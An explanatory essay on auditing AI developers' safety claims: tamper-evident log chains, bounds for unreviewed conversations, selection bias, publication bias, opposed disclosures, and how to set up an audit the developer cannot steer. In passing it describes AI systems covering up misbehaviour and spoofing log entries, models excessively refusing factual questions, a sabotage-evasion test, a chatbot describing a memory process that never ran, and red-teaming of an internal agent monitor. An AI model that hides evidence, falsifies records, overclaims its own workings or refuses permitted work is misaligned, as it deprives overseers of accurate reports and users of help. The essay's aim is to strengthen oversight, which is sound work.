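In October 2026 METR argued for treating the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. One long-established protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

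fingerprint of record n = hash of (fingerprint of record n − 1, followed by record n)

Simple arithmetic can stand in for the hash function. The chain starts from 0, and each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new record, and dividing by 97.

| Original record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the second record to 31 |
|---|---|---|
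| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | 27 | 34 |

The change to the second record alters every fingerprint after it. Deleting the second record would also show, because the chain would then end in 89 instead of 27. (A forger could easily beat this toy version, which has only 97 possible fingerprints. A common real one, SHA-256, has about 10^77.)

The chain gives no protection if the developer holds the only copy, because the developer can change a record and recalculate all the later fingerprints. The developer therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. This takes almost no effort and reveals practically nothing about the conversations, so privacy is no reason to refuse. An assessor who later receives the full log can recalculate the chain and compare it with the fingerprint the outsider holds. If they match, nobody has changed,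 removed or reordered the records it covers since the developer sent it.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the log was complete or true to begin with. A conversation that the software never recorded leaves no break in the chain. A false entry still gets a valid fingerprint, so the agents' spoofed entries would have passed the check. Hourly fingerprints held outside OpenAI could have shown whether anyone altered the Hugging Face messages between July 13 and July 20, but they would not have recovered the activity lost in resets.

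Detecting omissions requires a second record. For example, the billing system could give each conversation a consecutive number before the chatbot receives the first message, and the log could store that number. A conversation missing from the log would then leave a gap in the numbers, unless it had also bypassed billing.

### Why the system's own account is not a record

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested how far a system's own account of what it did can be trusted. They built Lita, a companion chatbot that was supposed to remember its users and develop through talking to them, and nine of their colleagues used it for about a month. They then compared Lita's descriptions of itself, the users' opinions of those descriptions, and the software's records of what had run.

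Lita's memory had three layers: facts about each user, a model of the user's habits, and a first-person story of how Lita was changing. The second and third layers were meant to grow by merging each new observation with similar old ones. The merging never worked in either layer because the software compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, and Japanese text has no spaces between words. In the habits layer, the software discarded 73.6% of the observations and never raised the confidence assigned to any of them.

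The users couldn't see this. On average they rated Lita's memory of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale, which was fair because the layer that stored facts worked. They rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the layer behind it had failed. They were more skeptical about Lita's inner life, and only one of the nine agreed that it felt itself changing and growing through their conversations. Even the developers found the fault only when they audited the records months later.

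Nine colleagues of the developers are far too few to show how often people believe such claims. But the fault is documented, and it shows that a system can fluently describe a process that never ran. Ikeda and Ishikawa classify each claim a system makes about itself as supported, contradicted or unresolved by the records. Their method requires the logs and source code, so an ordinary user can't apply it.

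If someone asks the health chatbot whether it has ever recommended a dangerous dose, it will generate an answer even though it may have no access to its past conversations. It would be about as likely to answer with a confident "no" if the true rate of dangerous recommendations were 1% as if it were 0.01%.

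## How to estimate a rate from selected samples and opposed accounts

Complete records still leave a rate uncertain if nobody has read most of them. Suppose the health chatbot's log passes every check, but reviewers read only 2% of the conversations and marked 0.01% of those as dangerous. An assessor can first work out a range for the overall rate without assuming anything about the other 98%, then add assumptions that others can dispute.

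### Bounds that assume nothing

The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = share reviewed × rate among reviewed + share unreviewed × rate among unreviewed

The assessor knows everything here except the rate among unreviewed conversations, which must lie between 0% and 100%. That gives two limits:

lowest possible rate = 2% × 0.01% + 98% × 0% = 0.0002%

highest possible rate = 2% × 0.01% + 98% × 100% = 98.0002%

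*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the gap between the limits equals the share of cases that nobody observed. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits the economist Charles Manski with pioneering this approach in 1989. Before then, researchers tended to look for assumptions strong enough to give a single answer, as if they would otherwise learn nothing. Manski argued that data can rule out some answers even when they don't identify a single correct one.

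In this case the bounds rule out almost nothing. The statistician William Cochran tried similar bounds in 1953 on surveys with missing answers, and according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) he gave them up because they were often very wide. The bounds are much narrower when little data is missing, as with the log that lacked 1% of the conversations in the billing records.

Even a very wide range is useful because it shows how much of a narrower estimate comes from assumptions. A developer whose staff read 2% of its conversations and that reports a rate of 0.01% for all of them assumes that the unread ones are as safe as the rest. That may be true, but the conversations they read contain no evidence for it.

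The bounds also don't account for chance. If there were ten million conversations, reviewers read 200,000 and found 20 dangerous ones. A 95% interval around a count of 20 runs from about 12 to 31, so the rate among conversations like the ones they read could be from 0.006% to 0.015%. That uncertainty is tiny compared with the 98 percentage points that come from not knowing what the unread conversations contain.

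### Narrowing the range

One way to narrow the range is to assume that unreviewed conversations are at most some number of times as dangerous as reviewed ones.

| Danger of unreviewed conversations, relative to reviewed ones | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.001% |
| The same | 0.01% |
| 10 times | 0.1% |
| 50 times | 0.5% |
| 102 times | 1% |

For the campaign group's figure of 1% to be right, the unread conversations must therefore be about 102 times as dangerous as the ones staff read. That is practically impossible if the reviewers picked conversations at random. It is more plausible if they read only conversations that users had rated highly, since someone who got a frightening answer would be unlikely to rate it highly. If they read conversations that software had flagged as worrying, the unread ones are probably safer, which would make the 0.01% figure too high.

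The disagreement is now about how the developer chose what to review, which the assessor can investigate.

Asking why each conversation went unread also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this with a study of HIV in Malawi, where test results were missing for different reasons. The method treats some kinds of missing result as no different from the observed ones and assumes nothing about the rest. This gives substantially narrower bounds on the share of people with HIV.

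Suppose the developer chose conversations for review at random, and 95% of all conversations went unread only because they weren't drawn. Another 2.5% were lost in a storage failure, and 0.5% were withheld because they came from hospitals that had paid for confidentiality. The random selection didn't depend on what the conversations contained, so the assessor can apply the reviewed rate to the 95%. This lowers the upper limit on the overall rate from 98% to about 3%. If engineers confirm that the storage failure was also unrelated to content, the limit falls to 0.51%, because only the hospital conversations remain unknown.

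The campaign group's 1% is now impossible, even if every hospital conversation was dangerous. (All of this takes the reviewers' labels and the group's definition of danger as given. If the reviewers missed half the dangerous answers they read, the limits would have to move.)

### What a large selected sample is worth

Suppose the campaign group asks users to donate their conversations and receives a million of the chatbot's billion. People who got an alarming answer may be more likely to donate, so even a sample this large could misstate the rate of alarming answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the resulting error.

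Let R be 1 for a donated conversation and 0 for any other, and let Y be 1 for a dangerous conversation and 0 for a safe one. Taking averages over all billion conversations:

rate in the sample = average of (R × Y) ÷ average of R

The average of R is f, the share of conversations in the sample. The true rate is the average of Y. Subtracting it gives the error:

error = [average of (R × Y) − average of R × average of Y] ÷ f

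The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation (ρ, which runs from −1 to 1) times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f × (1 − f)), and σ stands for that of Y. Dividing by f leaves:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

The error depends on how strongly being in the sample correlates with being dangerous, how much of the population is missing, and how much the conversations vary. The formula is plain algebra and holds for any sample, regardless of how it was collected.

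To see what the sample is worth, compare it with a random one. A random sample of n conversations has a typical error of σ ÷ √n. Setting the two errors equal gives the effective sample size, which Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, write in this form:

effective sample size = f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ ρ²

With a million conversations out of a billion, f is 0.001. If ρ is 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.001 ÷ 0.999 ÷ 0.000025, or about 40, so the group's estimate would be about as accurate as one from 40 conversations picked at random.

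A correlation of 0.005 looks negligible, but its effect depends on how common the outcome is.

| True share of conversations | Share in the million donated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% |

In the last row, the donated sample overstates the rate by a factor of 17. That happens if users donate about 1.7% of dangerous conversations and 0.1% of safe ones, which is easy to believe. Rare outcomes also limit the values ρ can take. At a true rate of 0.01%, ρ can't fall below about −0.0003, because at that value the sample contains no dangerous conversations. An assessor who tries different values of ρ should check that they are possible, and Meng gives the limits for yes-or-no outcomes.

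The usual margin of error doesn't account for selection bias. For the 50% row, it would be about 0.1 points either way, while the actual error is 7.9 points. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the formula to a poll on the 2024 US presidential election and shows that, if the share sampled and the correlation stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. Weighting doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Pollsters often quote an effective sample size that allows for their weights, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual version doesn't account for selection bias that remains after weighting.

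Estimating ρ requires a benchmark from outside the sample, because every conversation in the sample has an R of 1. Meng used the result of the 2016 US election to calculate a ρ of about −0.005 for people's willingness to tell pollsters that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, replies from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 randomly sampled replies.

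Official vaccination counts gave another benchmark for checking surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found that two very large surveys were 17 and 14 percentage points too high by May 2021. It also found that a survey of 250,000 people could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10. A large sample didn't ensure accuracy in India either. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys there with government records. The one with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, and the one with 2,700 was off by 14%.

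*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose. The correlation leaves out errors that don't come from sampling, and it can't show whether a survey is good for tracking trends. This objection is fair, and it also applies to donated conversations. If the same kinds of people donate every month and the share of dangerous conversations doubles, the chatbot has probably become more dangerous, even though the donations greatly overstate that share in both months.

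The best way to estimate the level of the rate is to use a value of ρ from a case where the rate was known. If the developer once reviewed a random sample from a month in which users also donated conversations, the assessor can calculate ρ for that month and see what rates it implies for other months.

### Corrections for publication bias

Sometimes the selected evidence is a set of test results rather than conversations. Scientists have developed ways to correct for the same problem in published studies, where it arises because journals prefer striking results. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, estimate how much more likely one kind of result is to be published than another, then adjust for the difference.

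One convincing way to estimate how selectively developers publish is to use replications. Suppose developers have published 100 safety tests, and an outside laboratory reruns each one on the same system with fresh questions. A result is good if the failure rate is below 1% and bad otherwise. If developers published everything, good results with bad reruns would be as common as bad results with good reruns, because only chance decides which of two identical tests comes out better. Suppose instead that 40 good results had bad reruns and only 4 bad results had good reruns. Then developers are ten times as likely to publish a good result as a bad one.

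The assessor can use that ratio to correct for the selection. Suppose 90 of the 100 published results are good and 10 are bad. If good results are ten times as likely to be published, each bad result represents ten times as many tests as a good one. The ratio of good to bad results across all tests is then 90 to 100, so about 47% of the tests came out well.

You can't use the correction to work out how many tests the developers ran. If they published every good result and a tenth of the bad ones, they ran 190 tests. If they published half the good ones and a twentieth of the bad ones, they ran 380. The share of good results is 47% in both cases.

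When there are no replications, Andrews and Kasy compare small studies with large ones. Without selection, the results of small studies should look like those of large studies with more noise added. If small studies with unimpressive results are scarcer than this predicts, someone probably left them out.

The replication method suggests that, for laboratory experiments in economics and psychology, statistically significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Comparing small and large studies led to similar conclusions. For research on the minimum wage, Andrews and Kasy estimate that studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies finding no significant effect. For research on deworming children, their results were consistent with no selection.

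These methods rely on assumptions that reports about AI systems often violate. The laboratory must rerun the same version under the same settings and publish every rerun, including those that confirm the original result. In the basic model, publication depends only on the measured result. That assumption fails if a developer hides a good score because its staff know the test was too easy. Comparing small and large tests fails if developers run larger tests on the systems that worry them most, because test size is then related to the true failure rate.

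Above all, the methods need many results. They can't correct a single figure such as the developer's 0.01%.

### When opposed parties reveal the truth

Courts use a different remedy, which is to hear from both sides. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when this succeeds. If a reader is about to settle on a failure rate that is too high, the developer gains by correcting it and will produce the evidence to do so. If the rate is too low, the campaigners will produce theirs. Neither party has anything useful to add only when the reader has reached the true rate. The reader doesn't need to be clever or suspicious, as long as the parties want opposite things and can prove what they know.

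Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi argued in 1995 that partial proof can be enough if the parties share the same information and can answer each other's claims. Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi modeled a naive jury in 1996. In their model, as summarized by Cao and Sun in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), evidence is costly to produce and the jury treats selected evidence as if it were random, but the jury reaches the right decision when both litigants produce evidence.

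The health chatbot doesn't fit this picture very well. If the true rate is high, the campaigners would want to prove it but couldn't, because they don't have the developer's logs. The argument also doesn't apply where the parties' interests coincide. Two rival developers may disagree about whose chatbot is safer while both preferring that nobody ask whether chatbots should give medical advice.

Unequal resources are another problem. Suppose every test of the chatbot gives its true safety score plus a normally distributed error. The developer runs 1,000 tests and publishes the best, and the campaigners run 10 and publish the worst. On average the developer's score is 3.24 standard deviations too high and the campaigners' is 1.54 too low. A reader who splits the difference gets:

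error of the midpoint = (3.24 − 1.54) ÷ 2 = 0.85 standard deviations

The midpoint favours whoever ran more tests. A reader who knows how many tests each side ran can correct the scores before taking the midpoint, by subtracting 3.24 from one and adding 1.54 to the other. The corrected scores should roughly agree. If they don't, probably either someone misreported how many tests they ran or the tests measured different things.

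Splitting the difference between two rates produces a number that no evidence supports, and the number depends on which kind of average is used. For 0.01% and 1%, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean is 0.1%, which is ten times the lower rate and a tenth of the higher.

A better way to combine the two accounts is to turn each into a range and see where the ranges overlap. If the developer's screening software catches between 5% and 50% of dangerous answers, with no false alarms, the developer's 0.01% becomes a range of 0.02% to 0.2%. If the campaigners' 1% comes from questions that are 2 to 20 times as likely to go wrong as ordinary ones, it becomes a range of 0.05% to 0.5%. If both sets of assumptions are right, the true rate is between 0.05% and 0.2%, which excludes both published figures.

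If the ranges hadn't overlapped, at least one assumption would have to be wrong. The overlap is also less likely to contain the true rate than either range alone. If each range has a 90% chance of containing it, the chance that the overlap does could be as low as 80%.

### Giving each side the same opportunity

In Cao and Sun's model, an institution can't force anyone to disclose evidence but can decide how much prominence each side gets. Two advocates, one who wants the reader's estimate to be higher and one who wants it lower, hold separate pools of true observations. The reader averages whichever observations appear.

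In one example, one observation in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If each fills half a page, the reader sees as many 9s as 4s and estimates an average of 6.5, because the equal space hides how rare the 9s are.

Suppose the institution instead assigns each observation a slot before anyone knows the results, and leaves the slot empty if the observation's owner withholds the result. With pools of equal size, the advocate who wants a higher estimate can fill only a fifth of their slots, while the other can fill four-fifths. The visible record is then 20% 9s and 80% 4s, which average to the correct answer of 5 without any adjustment by the reader.

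The arrangement works only if advocates can't move the weight of a withheld result to one they prefer. If they can move all of it, the answer goes back to 6.5. In a simplified version of the model, Cao and Sun find that letting advocates move even a small part can cause errors that no fixed division of prominence removes. The result also depends on large pools, and equal prominence is right when both pools come from the same population. Even then, the estimate is less precise than one based on every observation.

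For the chatbot, a regulator could give the developer and the campaigners 100,000 randomly chosen conversations each. At a true rate of 0.01%, the campaigners would publish about 10 dangerous ones and the developer about 99,990 safe ones, so the published rate would be right. Giving each side five minutes on a news programme would not produce an accurate rate. A regulator that could obtain 200,000 random conversations could count the dangerous ones itself. The model is more useful where several organizations own the evidence and can't be made to release it. The practical lesson there is to register tests in advance and show which results are missing.

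### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on August 27. Each had an interest in finding fault with its competitor, so its favorable findings about that competitor are the most believable.

Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models slightly outperformed o3 at keeping to an operator's instructions when a user tried to get around them. Claude did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on one jailbreak test, but OpenAI's staff reread many of the failures and concluded that the automated grader's mistakes caused most of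 the gap. OpenAI would have left out that conclusion if it had been trying to embarrass a competitor.

The unfavourable findings need more checking, because each company built its tests around its own models. OpenAI's testers found their instruction-conflict prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then used the same prompts on Claude. This probably made Claude look better, since the prompts targeted weaknesses in another company's models. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software it had optimized for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of transcripts.

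A handicap of this sort can also make a model look better. In a test of whether models could carry out sabotage without being noticed, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns and so made OpenAI's models less capable of completing the tasks, and therefore of sabotaging them.

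In their reports, Anthropic and OpenAI reached opposite findings about whether o3 or Claude models refuse more, but the findings can both be true because the tests used different kinds of requests. Anthropic found that o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of its transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. It used extreme scenarios, many of them involving requests that sounded dangerous. OpenAI found that Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, far more than o3. Those tests asked for facts about people and events without letting the models search the web. Averaging the two results would not give the refusal rate for any population of questions.

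Neither report shows how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's scores depended on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts, and Bowman and colleagues write that the absolute values "are not meaningful". OpenAI also warns against reading its results as rates of real-world misbehaviour.

The two companies were only partly opposed. They exchanged results before publication, and each relaxed some safeguards so the other could run its tests. Each knew that a report on its own models was about to appear, which gave it a reason to be polite. Both also gain if the public believes AI companies can police one another. The reports do criticize both companies' models, so this shared interest didn't suppress everything, but the companies might never have tested for a weakness that both preferred to leave alone.

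The exercise provides good evidence that certain failures happen, plus some comparisons that are more believable where the tester's own model did worse. For example, Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 gave detailed advice on attacking sporting events, which shows that this failure can happen, at least in a simulated setting with some safeguards turned off.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* summarizes the two companies' posts and adds no tests, so someone who reads all three pieces has read about two sets of tests. OpenAI's post also cites Anthropic's results as "external validation" of its internal finding that reasoning models do well. OpenAI's internal tests are separate evidence, but Anthropic's results appear in all three pieces and should count once.

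Treating each repeat of the same evidence as new is like counting one rumour separately for every insider who passes it on. If evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 appears in four places, counting each appearance as independent wrongly raises the ratio to 81 to 1.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the assessor traces each report to the record it is based on (a log, a set of test answers, one person's memory), groups the reports that share a record, and assigns each group a single likelihood ratio. A second analysis of the same record may catch mistakes in the first, but it can't supply information missing from the record.

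Tests run by different laboratories can still overlap, for example by using the same published questions or the same model as a grader. In Anthropic's exercise, Claude models scored the transcripts for misuse, refusals and several other behaviours. Any quirk in Claude's grading could therefore affect all of those scores, although the grader could rarely identify the model it was marking.

If the errors in n equally good estimates have a correlation of r with each other, their average is worth this many independent estimates:

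independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 between them provide about as much information as 1.7 independent estimates, and adding more with the same correlation can never raise that number to 2. A test with new questions and a different grader would add more information than ten more estimates of the same kind.

In the invented case, the campaign group and the former employee both say that the developer's figure is too low. They count as two sources if the group based its 1% on its own conversations with the chatbot. If the group also asked her what the internal tests had shown, much of its estimate comes from her memory, and the assessor should remove that part before combining the two. The developer's evidence can also overlap. If its 0.01% and its reply to the former employee both come from the same 200,000 reviewed conversations, the reply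 adds no new evidence for the figure.

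## How to arrange an audit that the developer cannot steer

An outside party could settle the dispute over the health chatbot by drawing conversations at random from the complete log, having doctors read them and publishing the number that contained dangerous advice. This would be an audit, an independent examination meant to verify a developer's claims. It needs the developer's cooperation because the developer holds the log. The developer will therefore want a say in who does the work, what they examine, which conversations they read, what else they see and what they publish. Control over any one of these can be enough to produce a flattering result without any false statements.

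### Who picks and pays the auditor

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Suppose a typical auditor would pass an unsafe chatbot 20% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time. If somebody else picks the auditor at random, a safe chatbot is almost 5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the developer can instead ask five auditors privately for their opinions and hire one that would pass the chatbot, an unsafe chatbot passes 67% of the time and a safe one almost always, so the safe one is only about 1.5 times as likely to pass.

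Auditors who want to be hired again may also go easy on a client that hasn't shopped around. The best evidence of this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half of the plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements, a step known as back-checking. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

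Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from who became an auditor.

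We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. The experiment also had advantages that an AI audit lacks. A second engineer can repeat a chimney reading, the law sets a limit for it, and Gujarat had enough competent audit firms to assign them by lottery. Few groups can assess the most advanced AI systems, and a lottery might assign biosecurity specialists to study deception. The health chatbot is easier to back-check than a factory in one respect, because a second team of doctors can reread exactly the same conversations, while the smoke measured on the first visit to a factory has gone by the second.

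In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend several of the same protections. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies. Such a body could also assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, as in Gujarat.

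METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and let it use their models for free, according to its *Featured Research*. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient, but an evaluator may still be lenient because it needs to stay on good terms with developers, a need METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said of evaluators' privileged access that "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

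The objection that paid auditors compete to be lenient is strong. Lenient auditors in Gujarat kept their reputations, presumably because nobody was repeating the measurements, so they looked the same as strict ones. This weakens the usual reply that a lenient auditor loses its reputation and then nobody wants its certificates. If the lack of repeat measurements is the right explanation, back-checks matter more than who pays the auditor, but the experiment didn't test the two separately.

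Choosing the reviewer doesn't guarantee the developer a favorable review either. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research, and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR takes no fee, so this case doesn't show how a firm that depends on fees would have behaved.

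From 2028, the Illinois statute SB 315 will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Each developer will hire its own auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The audit covers whether the developer met the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass it while publishing a misleading failure rate for its chatbot.

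### Who defines the scope

An honest auditor can still give a misleading answer if the developer sets the question. The health chatbot's developer might ask only about English conversations since March, exclude hospitals, and define dangerous advice as advice that could kill. Each restriction has some justification, but together they could lower the reported rate of dangerous advice from 1% to 0.01%.

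The auditors should start from the developer's published claim. Before they see any data, they should write down what counts as dangerous advice and which conversations they will include. The developer can comment on both. If it insists on an exclusion, the report should give the reason and the share of conversations affected, so that readers can work out how much the exclusion might hide.

When outsiders only review the developer's own argument, the developer still chooses the argument. METR's earlier work on Anthropic's risk reports was mostly this kind of review. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A reviewer with such material can find flaws in the argument, as METR did in May, but is less likely to find a problem that the argument omits.

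Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because a model that passes its tests can still be unsafe if the company guards it badly or ignores warnings. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research group, set a narrower minimum for developers' internal use of AI. They say evaluators should check whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its AI agents, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether the models are aligned, which roughly means they pursue the goals their developers intend.

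OpenAI set narrower limits still when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but anyone can check the footnote.)

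Apollo Research will test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. A single authentic counterexample would refute that claim, so Apollo's evaluators should be free to follow any lead. But when auditors estimate a rate, they can steer the count as easily as a developer can if they are able to change the definition or the population after they start reading. Auditors who do both should therefore report their planned count separately from anything they found by following leads.

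### Who draws the sample

If the developer draws the sample, it can draw again until it likes the result. Suppose 1% of the health chatbot's conversations are dangerous. A random sample of 300 has only a 4.9% chance of containing none of them, but a developer that privately draws 20 such samples has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean sample to hand over.

The auditors can keep the developer from steering the audit by fixing the list of conversations before anyone picks from it. First, the developer sends the auditors a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete log. The auditors then generate the random numbers that select the conversations, perhaps from the next day's lottery results and a formula published in advance. This prevents the developer from swapping records unnoticed. It also prevents the auditors from going looking for bad conversations, a safeguard the developer can reasonably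 insist on.

Written test questions need to be hidden from the developer, which could otherwise train its system to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes evaluations that do this. Google DeepMind staff write that in one arrangement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve prompts for its AILuminate safety test so that it can rotate them.

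### How many conversations to read

If the readers make no mistakes, even 300 random conversations can separate the developer's rate from the campaign group's:

chance of finding no dangerous conversation if the rate is 0.01% = 0.9999^300 = 97%

chance of finding no dangerous conversation if the rate is 1% = 0.99^300 = 4.9%

A clean sample therefore favours the developer's figure by about 20 to 1. But it does little to distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, since a chatbot with a 0.1% rate would also produce a clean sample 74% of the time.

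The rule of three is a quick way to see what a clean sample excludes. Take the highest rate, p, at which n random conversations would still have a 5% chance of containing nothing dangerous:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Random conversations read | Highest rate compatible with finding none (95% confidence) | Chance of finding none if the rate is 0.1% | Chance of finding none if the rate is 0.01% |
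|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 74% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | nearly 0% | 5% |

The same rule gives how many conversations the auditors need to read to catch a failure of a given frequency. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens in 0.1% of conversations, they have to read about 3,000.

The auditors should publish the number of dangerous conversations they find and the range of rates it implies. Three in 30,000, for example, would imply a rate between about 0.002% and 0.03%. They should not require a sample of 30,000 with no dangerous conversations as proof of the 0.01% figure. If that figure is exactly right, the sample should contain about three, and an honest developer would fail the test 95% of the time. The auditors should also fix the sample size in advance, so that nobody can stop the count after a lucky run or extend it after an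 unlucky one.

Reading 30,000 conversations at three minutes each would take one doctor 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. If only one conversation in ten concerns a symptom, and all the dangerous advice is in those, then those 3,000 contain as many dangerous answers as the full 30,000, and reading them takes only 150 hours. This works only if the other nine-tenths are harmless, which the auditors can't confirm quickly. Finding no dangerous answers in 300 of them would show only that the rate is unlikely to exceed 1%. Most people would accept that questions about opening hours are harmless, but the software that decides which conversations to leave out deserves more scrutiny, especially if the developer wrote it.

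### Mistakes in judging the conversations

Doctors will miss some dangerous advice and object to some that is harmless. If they catch a share s of the dangerous conversations, the rule of three becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

If readers catch 70% of the cases they are looking for, a clean sample of 3,000 rules out only rates above 0.14%, and the ratio of 20 to 1 from a clean sample of 300 falls to about 8 to 1.

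False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. If readers wrongly flag one safe conversation in 200, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 15 false alarms. If the true rate of dangerous conversations is 0.01%, the sample will contain 0.3 of them on average. An audit that published the raw count would put the rate at about 0.5%, roughly fifty times too high.

Auditors can reduce false alarms by sending every flagged conversation to a second panel, mixed in with unflagged ones so that the panel doesn't know which are which. Auditors can also measure how much the first readers miss by planting conversations known to be dangerous. If the readers catch 80 of 100 planted conversations, they probably catch between 71% and 87% of dangerous conversations of that kind. The planted conversations have to be as subtle as the dangerous ones they stand in for, or the readers will look better than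 they are.

The auditors should also appoint and train the readers. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed, so many answers are borderline, and whoever writes the readers' instructions can influence how those answers are judged, in either direction. The auditors should publish the instructions with some borderline examples.

### What access the auditors get

Auditors have to rely more on the developer's word when they can see less for themselves. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to this reliance. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company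 large enough to matter. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and the top two levels not yet feasible.

The levels would help readers because "independently audited" can currently describe anything from a week of testing through a public interface to months inside the company. But they don't specify how to carry out an audit. Charnock and colleagues address this with embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with almost as much access as an employee. They point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously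 unknown vulnerabilities.

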